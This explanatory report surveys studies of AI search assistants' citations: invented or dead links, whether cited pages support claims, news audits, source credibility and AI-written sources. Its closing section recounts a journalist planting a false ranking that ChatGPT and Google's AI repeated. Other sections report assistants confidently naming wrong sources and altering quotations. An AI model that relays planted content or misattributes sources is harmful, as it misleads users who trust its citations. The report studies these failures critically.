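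The share of dead real pages that Rao and colleagues' test would label as hallucinated may not be small. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up 5.4 million addresses of real pages from Pew's study. Of all the addresses, 26 percent were dead, and 10 percent were dead with no copy in the Wayback Machine. The test would therefore label about four in ten of the dead pages as hallucinated. Among general web pages, it would mislabel about half of the dead ones.

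Archive coverage depends heavily on the kind of page. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) found archived copies for 35 to 90 percent of addresses, depending on the source of the sample. Gaps may be growing, since some publishers now block the archive for fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. Fortune (2026) cites a count of 241 sites that do so.

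The archive's figures allow a rough correction. If the archive lacks 10 dead pages for every 16 it has, then for every 16 links the test labels as stale, it should mislabel about 10 links to pages that once existed as hallucinated. The last column applies this ratio to Rao and colleagues' results.

| System | Stale | Labeled hallucinated | Expected mislabeled real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research agent | 5.2% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
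| OpenAI's research agent | 6.6% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Gaps in the archive could explain essentially all the supposed hallucinations from OpenAI's agent and both Claude models, but only about a quarter of those from Google's agent and none of GPT-4o's. The correction is crude because assistants may cite pages that are better archived than those in Pew's sample, in which case gaps would explain fewer of the hallucinations.

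About 34 of GPT-4o's links failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues conclude that the model fabricated them all. That may be right, but a processing error could produce the same result. Their program extracted addresses from the text by pattern matching. If such a program includes a stray character after an address, it turns a working link into one that is dead and unarchived.

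In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) describes making this kind of mistake. He had reported that 17.0 percent of the references in 50 academic survey papers led to nothing. When he repeated the audit using the papers' source files, he found that only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14 percent, were fabricated. The original figure was wrong partly because a program captured text beyond the end of valid identifiers. There is no direct evidence that this happened to Rao and colleagues, and they have released their data, so others can check.

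Their count also treats timeouts and "too many requests" errors as dead links. When they opened a sample of unclear addresses in a real browser, 99 percent of those with the "too many requests" error worked. Other mistakes make the hallucination rate too low, such as when a website returns its home page for an invented address. Because there are mistakes in both directions, the rates are estimates, not lower bounds.

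### Why ordinary conversations show fewer invented links

Amani and colleagues ran a similar test on user-donated conversations. They labeled only 1 to 2 percent of the addresses cited by ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as hallucinated, and a smaller share of those cited by Grok. In their API test with models from 2026, the rate was 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and below 0.2 percent for GPT-5.3-chat and Grok-4.3.

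The model didn't invent most of these addresses. Of the 3,482 that the test labeled hallucinated in the conversations, 3,387 had appeared in the assistant's own search results. DeepSeek's data shows this most clearly, because its format attaches citations only to search results, yet the test still labeled 1.7 percent of them hallucinated. These addresses probably pointed to real pages that had disappeared without being archived. A few may have come from invented links in AI-written pages, which Law suggests can get into a crawler's database.

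That leaves 95 addresses that were dead, unarchived and absent from the search results, or about one in 1,900 citations. This is a better estimate of how often the models made up an address, though it misses any made-up ones among the links the researchers couldn't classify.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies:

- **Task:** A reply in an ordinary conversation cites a few pages, while a research report may cite a hundred and pass each address through several models.
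- **Models and software:** Many of the conversations involved newer models, and nearly all the links came from search results.
- **Method:** Amani and colleagues looked for an archived copy only if the website explicitly reported that the page didn't exist (error 404 or 410). They classified timeouts, server errors and blocked requests as unknown, which covered about 10 percent of ChatGPT's citations.

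Link age probably isn't the reason, since some of the conversations were years old and their pages had more time to disappear.

Other studies suggest that the measured rate of broken links depends on both the method and the models. Ahrefs counted only 404 errors and found them for 2.38 percent of the addresses ChatGPT cited, compared with 0.84 percent of those in Google's top 20 results. It could check only addresses its crawler already knew, so it probably missed many invented ones. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links* reports a similar count, with 1.22 percent for ChatGPT and 0.56 percent for AI Overviews. Both companies sell search-marketing tools.

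In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave newer models research questions, some from the same benchmark that Rao and colleagues used. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 percent of links worked, even though this test counted timeouts and blocked pages as failures. Newer models therefore seem to do better on long research tasks too, although the researchers ran them in their own agent rather than in the companies' products. Applying one test to both sets of links would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in method.

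### Letting the model check its links

Rao and colleagues also built a link checker, urlhealth, that a model can use while writing. It classifies each address as working, dead but archived, probably hallucinated, or unknown. The model can then replace bad links and check again. The researchers tried this on 435 of the expert questions.

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
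| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The checker probably helps a great deal, but exactly how much is uncertain. GPT-5.1 had 46 addresses per question in the main test and 11 in this one. If the "before" figures come from the same search records as the main test, some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing everything the search found with the few pages the model chose. A better comparison would have the model choose its links both with and without the checker. Another table in the paper also lists GPT-5.1's remaining dead and hallucinated links as 2.4 percent, not 0.6 percent.

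The "after" figures leave out links that the checker couldn't classify, which made up 10 to 20 percent of the total. In the browser test of such links, 11 percent were dead. If the same share applies here, another 1 to 2 percent of all links don't work.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but often ignored its reports. It proposed flagged links repeatedly, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of its final links still didn't work. Software could remove links the checker flags as dead without relying on the model. It should keep links marked unknown, since most of them lead to working sites, often behind a paywall or a block on bots.

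### What a working link doesn't prove

A link checker tests whether a website returns a page, but not whether it is the right page. Some sites return an error page with the status code for success, and others redirect every unknown address to the home page. So an invented address for a heat-pump report could pass the check and take the user to the test institute's home page.

A reference can also give the correct address but describe the paper wrongly. One of the fabricated references that İlter found had the correct identifier for a real paper, Self-Refine, but its authors were invented and its title had "with GPT-4" added. A link checker would not have caught the error. Even the right page may not support the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the facts that those 11 models cited them for.

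A model that has to replace a dead link may make this problem worse by choosing any working page on the same subject. Rao and colleagues measured whether the replacements worked, not whether they supported the text.

A dead link doesn't prove that the claim is false or that the model invented the source. The user can search for the page's title, since the page may have moved, and look up the old address in the Wayback Machine. If neither search finds the page, the user should treat the claim as unsourced until another page confirms it.

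## Whether the linked pages support the answer

Researchers measure how often the linked pages support an answer by splitting the answer into separate statements and checking each one against those pages.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures are common:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

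Citation recall is easier to calculate than the recall of a list of links, because all the statements are in the answer and nobody has to know what else is on the web.

Suppose an assistant writes five statements about a field trial of heat pumps and attaches six citations.

| Statement | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pumps had an average coefficient of performance of 2.1 at −20 °C | 2 | 2 | Yes |
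| A university ran the trial | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The trial covered 12 houses | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The houses needed no backup heating | 2 | 0 | No |
| No manufacturer paid for the trial | 0 | 0 | No |

Citation recall is 3/5 = 0.60 and citation precision is 4/6 = 0.67. The statement about funding lowers recall but not precision, because it has no citations. Recall gives it the same weight as the statement about the number of houses, although the funding statement matters most to someone looking for independent tests.

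An assistant could raise recall at the expense of precision by attaching every page it retrieved to every sentence. If it cited only one page, for its safest statement, precision would be perfect but recall would be poor. Copying sentences word for word from the sources would give a perfect score on both measures, even if the answer was unhelpful.

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied these measures to AI search early on, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Xu and colleagues cite it among the audits that found high rates of unsupported claims. Many later studies define support differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

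### Nearly 100,000 claims in AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to check the text of the AI Overviews they had collected in spring 2026. The model split each Overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the Overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Share of 98,020 claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
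|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | Both 2023 and 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon that never enters orbit |
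| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival | Other sellers, but not AXS |

The researchers counted "clear" and "vague" claims as supported, which left 11.0 percent of claims unsupported. For 4.1 percent of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with each other. For the other 7.0 percent, the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim.

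The test is lenient in two ways. A claim passes if any cited page supports it, even when the link next to the claim goes to a different page. The claim about the Oscars also passes, although the page gives the time for a different year. Counting "vague" claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4 percent.

The rate also depends on whether researchers count claims or answers. 11 percent of claims lacked support, but 58 percent of the Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78 percent of Overviews with 13 claims would have at least one, so the unsupported claims are somewhat concentrated in a smaller share of Overviews. In 205 Overviews, or 2.7 percent, fewer than half the claims had support.

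Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of an Overview's sources was largely independent of how accurately it reported them. Choosing a good page and paraphrasing it correctly are separate tasks, so Google could cite only excellent websites and still publish claims that those websites don't support. The mistake about Artemis II, for example, came from an Overview whose source described the flight correctly.

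### Why a claim missing from the cited pages may be true

The 7.0 percent of claims labeled "omitted" may include many that are true, and even some that a cited page supports. One reason is that the researchers didn't collect text from nine social media and video platforms, including YouTube, the website that Overviews cite most. About 60 percent of the claims labeled "incorrect" or "omitted" came from Overviews that linked to at least one of these platforms. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the linked pages there supported all of those claims, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent.

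That calculation slightly overcorrects. If a video supported a claim that another cited page contradicted, the researchers' rules would still count the claim as unsupported because the sources conflict. Removing only the "omitted" claims gives about 6.7 percent. Even this figure is right only if the missing pages support all of those claims, which is unlikely.

Live information causes a different problem. The cited pages supported only 48 percent of claims in the Climate category, which was mostly weather forecasts. The Overviews took temperatures and wind speeds from Google's live weather data. By the time the researchers downloaded the cited pages, often hours or days later, the figures had changed, so the Overview may have been right when it appeared. Searches about school closings had the same problem on a smaller scale.

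A model can also add a correct fact from its training, or from a page it read but didn't cite. Readers can't use the links to verify it.

Other errors could make the 11.0 percent too low. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two labels overstated the support. One was among the 20 "clear" labels. Most claims got that label, so an error rate of one in 20 would affect about 4 percent of all claims, though some of those would still have looser support. With only 20 examples, the true error rate could be close to zero or as high as one in four.

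### Where the claims in chatbot answers come from

For chatbot replies, Amani and colleagues looked for support first in the pages linked immediately after a claim, then in the other cited pages, and finally in the pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite.

Between 30 and 46 percent of claims had support on the pages cited next to them. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent had support only on uncited pages. The 53 percent figure may be Grok's, which cited fewer than one page per reply on average in the donated conversations. The researchers found no support on any of these pages, cited or uncited, for at least 15 to 20 percent of claims.

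By this measure, the page linked beside a claim supports it less than half the time. That is far worse than the figure for AI Overviews, but much of the difference may come from the method, since Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any cited page supported it.

Amani and colleagues also had a language model with web search rate the claims for factual accuracy, from 1 to 5. These are the average scores in the donated conversations:

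| Where the researchers found support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent citation | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Retrieved but uncited page | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| Nowhere | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims with no support scored lowest on every platform, and the API test showed the same pattern for the three models it covered. The gap is uncertain for Claude's conversations, where the plausible range for unsupported claims runs from 2.51 to 4.20. Claims supported only by an uncited page scored almost as well as those with a citation, so their main problem is that the reader can't see where the information came from.

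The researchers suggest that the unsupported claims came from the models' parametric knowledge. Some probably did, but a claim would also end up in this group if its source had changed or had blocked the researchers' program. The low scores may also be partly circular, because a claim that appears on few web pages is hard for the researchers to trace and hard for the judge to confirm, so the judge may give it a low score even if it's true. Checking a sample of these claims by hand would help separate obscure facts from false ones.

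### Tests on news questions

News is hard for AI search because stories change quickly and many claims are disputed. The newest tests mostly check whether chatbots repeat falsehoods. In August 2026, the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, published a test based on false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that all six chatbots caught this falsehood.

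The chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are encouraging for chatbots, but they don't show whether the linked pages supported the answers. A chatbot could correct the claim about the monastery and still cite a page that doesn't mention it.

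An answer can also mislead even when every sentence is accurate. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgment, which could make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. Citation recall wouldn't detect this, because it scores each statement separately and doesn't measure what the answer leaves out.

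*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest of these news tests for problems with sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from their audiences, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists graded 2,709 responses on accuracy, sources, context, opinion presented as fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

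They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by inaccuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Excluding Gemini's responses would lower the share of responses with a significant sourcing issue from 31 to 18 percent.

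The sourcing category is broader than citation recall or precision because it includes answers with no sources and statements about sources that a reader can't verify. The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as, for the German international broadcaster DW, "Use DW sources where possible". Few ordinary users do this, and it may have encouraged assistants to credit a broadcaster with information from elsewhere.

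One of Gemini's answers combined several of these failures. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France program as fact and altered a quotation. Its link for the program led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. Gemini also relied on a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it.

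Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites the EBU's 45 and 31 percent figures. It also reports that 10 percent of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

### Tracing a quotation to its source

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It tested each tool on ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries.

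Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60 percent of its queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered.

The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free equivalents but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined fewer questions. If a free tool gives 40 right and 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, for example, and its paid version gives 50 right and 45 wrong, which one is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

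Some of the citation errors matter more to publishers than to readers. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. A reader can still check a fact on the copy, but the newspaper loses the visit and the credit. Licensing deals didn't guarantee correct citations. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the paper's owner had a partnership with OpenAI.

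The 60 percent figure comes from asking tools to trace unfamiliar paragraphs, so it doesn't measure how often links in ordinary answers fail to support the text. Citing the right page should be easier when an assistant writes from pages it has just retrieved, because it already has their addresses. The stronger finding is that most of the tools were more likely to name a wrong source than to report that they couldn't find the right one.

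### Objections to the tests

Companies have replaced the models in the Tow Center and EBU tests several times, but newer systems still make claims that their links don't support. Xu and colleagues found such claims in AI Overviews from March and April 2026, and Amani and colleagues found them in models released between February and May of that year. Current rates may be lower, because neither study includes models from this fall, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the assistants were already improving in 2025. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second, though the BBC switched to the free versions for the second round.

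The overall percentage of responses with problems depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose, but not all the questions in these studies were hard. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that the Tow Center's test may not reflect typical use, though a Google search for each excerpt returned the original article within the first three results. The EBU's questions came from real audiences, and some were very easy. Journalists found significant issues, not counting sources, in 48 percent of responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9 percent even for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

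The objection that the tests lack a human baseline is harder to answer. Journalists and Wikipedia editors also cite pages that don't fully support their sentences, and neither 2025 test measured how often. Google's perfect record on the Tow Center's excerpts isn't a fair baseline, because the researchers chose only excerpts that Google could find. The NPR test compares chatbots with search engines, but on falsehoods rather than citations. To find out whether assistants are worse than people, researchers could have journalists answer the EBU's questions with links, then have reviewers grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. Someone deciding whether to check a link, though, mainly needs to know the assistants' own error rate.

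The largest counts are open to doubt because they rely on automated judges. Amani and colleagues had three people judge whether the cited page supported the claim in 30 examples. The automated judge matched the majority 93 percent of the time, but the people agreed with each other only 78 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This score can be low when nearly all the examples have the same answer, but it may also mean that people disagree about what counts as support. The researchers also used a different judge for each platform, so differences between platforms may partly reflect differences between judges.

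The check by Xu and colleagues is more reassuring, because the two people who reviewed the labels agreed almost perfectly, at 0.94. Human graders have weaknesses too. The EBU's journalists were judging how AI products treated their own employers' work while the EBU was calling for regulators to act, so they may have been stricter than a neutral reader. They were also well placed to notice a distorted report.

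The pages may have changed after the assistant answered. This is a serious problem for the donated conversations, some of which were years old. It's a smaller problem for the API test, where the researchers also found no support for a substantial share of claims. For AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues removed many of the searches for live information and set the Climate category aside. In the other 18 categories, 86 to 95 percent of claims then had support. Future studies could avoid the problem by saving each cited page as soon as the answer arrives.

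Answers also change when a query is repeated. The Tow Center sent each query to each tool only once, and Columbia Journalism Review warns that repeating the test would probably produce different responses. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact gave the first report in its series on chatbots a title that describes the same problem, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and got another Overview, the text was identical only 0.06 percent of the time. As with the choice of sources, much of this variation averages out over many answers.

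### Supported claims and true claims

Citation recall and precision measure whether the linked pages support an answer, not whether the answer is true. Suppose an assistant wrote that Ukraine had bombed the monastery in Kyiv and linked to a pro-Kremlin post making that accusation. The post would fully support the statement, so the answer would score perfectly on both measures even though the statement was false. Conversely, an Overview could give the right temperature in a weather forecast and still fail the test because the cited page had since been updated.

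By checking a link, a user can therefore learn whether the page supports the answer, but not whether the claim is true. For the heat-pump request, a manufacturer's brochure might fully support the sentence "This model keeps its full output at −25 °C," and the user would still need an independent test to find out whether it does.

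## Source quality and attempts to influence the results

A page can fully support an answer and still be a poor source, like the manufacturer's brochure in the last example. A source may belong to a website that often gets facts wrong, or a language model may have written it. Someone may also have published it to influence what AI search assistants recommend.

### Are the sources in AI Overviews more credible than ordinary results?

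Two large studies disagree about the credibility of the websites that Google's AI Overviews cite. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Overviews linked to fewer high-credibility websites and more low-credibility ones than Google's ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited more credible websites than the rest of the results page.

Aral and colleagues collected results for 11,372 searches, most of them from public collections of questions people had asked online. They ran the searches in 7 countries in 2024 and 243 countries in 2025. They measured credibility with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates media outlets, and combined its medium and low categories. The ratings covered only 18.7 percent of the websites in Overviews and 20.8 percent of those in ordinary results, so the finding leaves out about four-fifths of the links. The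 difference is statistically significant, but even a small difference would be with 2.8 million search results.

Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of a website. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. They could score 60.4 percent of the links in Overviews and 48.6 percent of the other links on the first page. The average score was 0.732 for Overviews and 0.611 for the whole first page.

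Much of this gap probably comes from social media. Half of the first-page links went to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14.2 percent of the links in Overviews. But many of those links are far down the page, where few people look, so Xu and colleagues also compared each query's Overview with only the top results.

| Ordinary results included | Average score, Overview | Average score, ordinary results |
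|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The sources in Overviews are more credible than the results page as a whole but slightly less credible than the first three results.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because Media Bias/Fact Check sorts websites into broad classes, which hides differences within each class. This can't be the whole explanation, because Overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison using that service's ratings for factual reporting. Differences in the searches may matter more. Xu and colleagues used trending queries in the United States in March and April 2026, while most of the other study's data came from outside the United States in the fall of 2025, when Overviews had only recently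 reached many countries. Google may have improved its choice of sources in between, or may choose better ones for American news and sports than for general questions asked elsewhere. Applying both measures to the same links would show how much of the disagreement comes from the ratings.

The study by Aral and colleagues covers rated media websites around the world in 2025, and the one by Xu and colleagues covers popular American searches in spring 2026. Neither yet supports a general claim that Overviews have better or worse sources than ordinary search.

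### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages cited in Overviews with the first five ordinary results for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. A program scored each page on six criteria, such as whether it gave dates, disclosed its funding and named a qualified author. The cited pages scored lower on four criteria and about the same on the other two. Xu and colleagues found similar results in their comparison with the top results.

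The differences between the pages cited in Overviews and those in the ordinary results were small. The largest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, was on whether a page had a qualified author or came from a government or academic institution. Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results had more pages from academic health systems and government agencies.

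Better sources didn't clearly lead to better answers. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade each Overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The grades were almost unrelated to the scores of the cited pages, and Overviews without sources got about the same grades as the rest. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the Overviews contained at least one such claim.

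One possible reason is that the six criteria mostly measure how transparent a page's origins are, and a page with a named author can still be wrong. Another is that Google's model wrote some answers from what it learned in training and found sources for them afterward. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Testing the same model with search turned off would help distinguish them.

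The questions came from a benchmark for chatbots and were longer than most Google searches. This probably explains why 9.4 percent of the Overviews cited no sources, while every Overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, the share without sources fell to 5.8 percent.

### Comparing assistants

Rankings of the assistants also depend on the measure. In *SourceBench* (2026), the pages GPT-5 cited had an average quality score of 89.1, compared with 78.5 for Perplexity's Sonar Pro and 79.9 for Google's ordinary results. But *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that Perplexity cited a higher proportion of highly credible sources than the other assistants tested, including GPT-5. The tests used different questions and definitions of quality, and newer models have replaced most of these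 systems, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose one assistant over another today.

The assistants also differ in the kinds of websites they cite. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3 percent of the sources for OpenAI's SearchGPT, compared with about 10 percent for both AI Overviews and ordinary Google results. An encyclopedia is usually a safe source for an established fact but is unlikely to contain results from last winter's heat-pump tests.

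Ratings of whole websites would be a poor guide to those tests anyway. A small laboratory may have no rating, however careful its work, and a respected website may host a page that someone else wrote to take advantage of its reputation. Google gives the example of a medical website with a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos". A rating of the whole website would give that page the same score as the site's medical articles.

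### Pages written by AI

*Synthetic Sources?*, a May 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, checked how often assistants cite AI-generated pages. The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 3,056 of these, or 16 percent.

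| Assistant | Flagged pages | Reported share of its cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's share is probably too low because it is a percentage of all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they could read the same proportion of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole sample, ChatGPT's rate among readable pages would be about 10 percent, still far below Copilot's.

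Health questions had the highest share of AI-generated sources. Pangram flagged 16.3 percent of the pages cited for health, 13.3 percent for the environment and about 11 percent for politics. The paper describes environmental questions as having the most AI-generated sources, which is true of the number of pages, 1,633.

These rates depend on how often the detector, Pangram, is wrong. It made no mistakes on a test set of 200 human and 200 AI-generated texts, but with so few human texts, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 1.5 percent. At that rate, people would have written around 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages. The rate could be higher on the live web, because the human texts in the test all dated from before 2022, and many people now use AI to polish their own writing.

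Missed pages are probably a bigger problem. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, and it missed 31 percent. Another detector, GPTZero, missed 30 percent, and the two disagreed about 19 articles. If Pangram missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among the cited sources and raised no false alarms, the true share of AI-generated sources would be about 23 percent. But the researchers couldn't confirm that AI had written all 105 articles, so some of the apparent misses may have been correct.

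AI-generated text can be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were medical papers on PubMed Central, a US government archive, and their authors may have used AI to improve their English. The 28 pages that Pangram flagged on Factually are more worrying. Factually describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." A user who clicks a link to such a page may think it independently confirms the assistant's answer, even though language models wrote both.

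The audit didn't test whether the flagged pages were false. It also didn't check ordinary search results for the same questions, so it can't show whether assistants favor AI-generated pages or just cite them as often as they appear in search results.

### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web pages so that AI search assistants cite or recommend them more often. It resembles search engine optimization (SEO), which aims to rank pages higher in ordinary search results. Common advice is to add frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, the author's name, or structured data, which is code that labels items such as prices and dates.

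Chen and Koudas tested this advice using the 90 days of commercial questions described earlier. They compared pages across all websites, then compared each page only with others on the same website.

| Feature of the page | Difference in citations, across websites | Difference in citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
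| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

Every feature seems to help in the comparison across websites, and all those differences are statistically significant, but none of the differences within websites is significant. This is because popular websites use these features more. FAQ blocks appear on 43 percent of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23 percent of pages from the least-cited quarter. The apparent benefit of FAQ blocks in the comparison across websites therefore reflects the popularity of the sites that use them.

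This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Suppose a large heat-pump retailer and a small one have 100 pages each:

| Website | Pages with an FAQ | Average citations | Pages without an FAQ | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer | 80 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| Small retailer | 20 | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| Both together | 100 | 7.4 | 100 | 3.6 |

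In this invented example, pages with an FAQ get fewer citations than pages without one on both websites. When the two sites are combined, pages with an FAQ get twice as many, because most of them belong to the large retailer. A consultant who saw only the last row might advise the small retailer to add FAQs to all its pages, but this wouldn't make the retailer more popular.

When pages on the same website were compared, those that more closely matched people's questions still got more citations. A page got 15.5 percent more citations if its best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to a question, and 14.1 percent more if its title was. Both results passed all five of the researchers' statistical tests. The effect of titles came mainly from Gemini and was absent for ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT's queries differ more from the user's wording. A laboratory might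 therefore get more citations with the title "Heat pump tests at −20 °C" than with "Technical Report 14", and readers would find it more useful too.

Chen and Koudas observed existing pages without editing any, so they can't be sure that a better match causes more citations. On companies' own websites, where many pages share a template, no feature passed all five tests. Page features explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website, compared with 32 percent for what its search retrieved. A publisher can improve a title but has little control over the queries an assistant writes.

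Despite these results, layout may still matter once a search has found a page. In the CITECHOICE experiments described earlier, a model that had already been given a page cited it more often per answer when the page had headings and lists. An FAQ block might help in the same way.

Google's guide for site owners also describes much of this advice as unnecessary for Google Search, including special files for AI, splitting text into tiny pieces, and rewriting pages just for AI systems. The guide covers only Google's products, and Google has an interest in discouraging attempts to influence its results. But its position on structured data fits the evidence from Chen and Koudas. They also cite a separate benchmark in which most GEO methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional SEO still worked.

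### Planted rankings

Some people try to influence the answers with false information. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, described a test from February 2026 that took him 20 minutes. On his personal website, he published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he ranked himself first based on a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's AI then repeated the ranking to people who asked, but Claude didn't. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reported that the claim had spread to the AI tools by the next day.

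Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website doesn't get much traffic. He started the test after a tip that people across the internet were using the same trick. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* quotes him as saying he found cases where ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews gave biased answers about health and personal finance. A false ranking of clinics or savings accounts could do much more harm than one of hot-dog eaters.

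One planted page can't show how often such attempts succeed. It also doesn't show that Claude is better at recognizing them, because Claude's search may not have found the article. A better test would be to plant harmless false claims on many subjects, record which assistants retrieve each page, and repeat the questions after companies change their systems.

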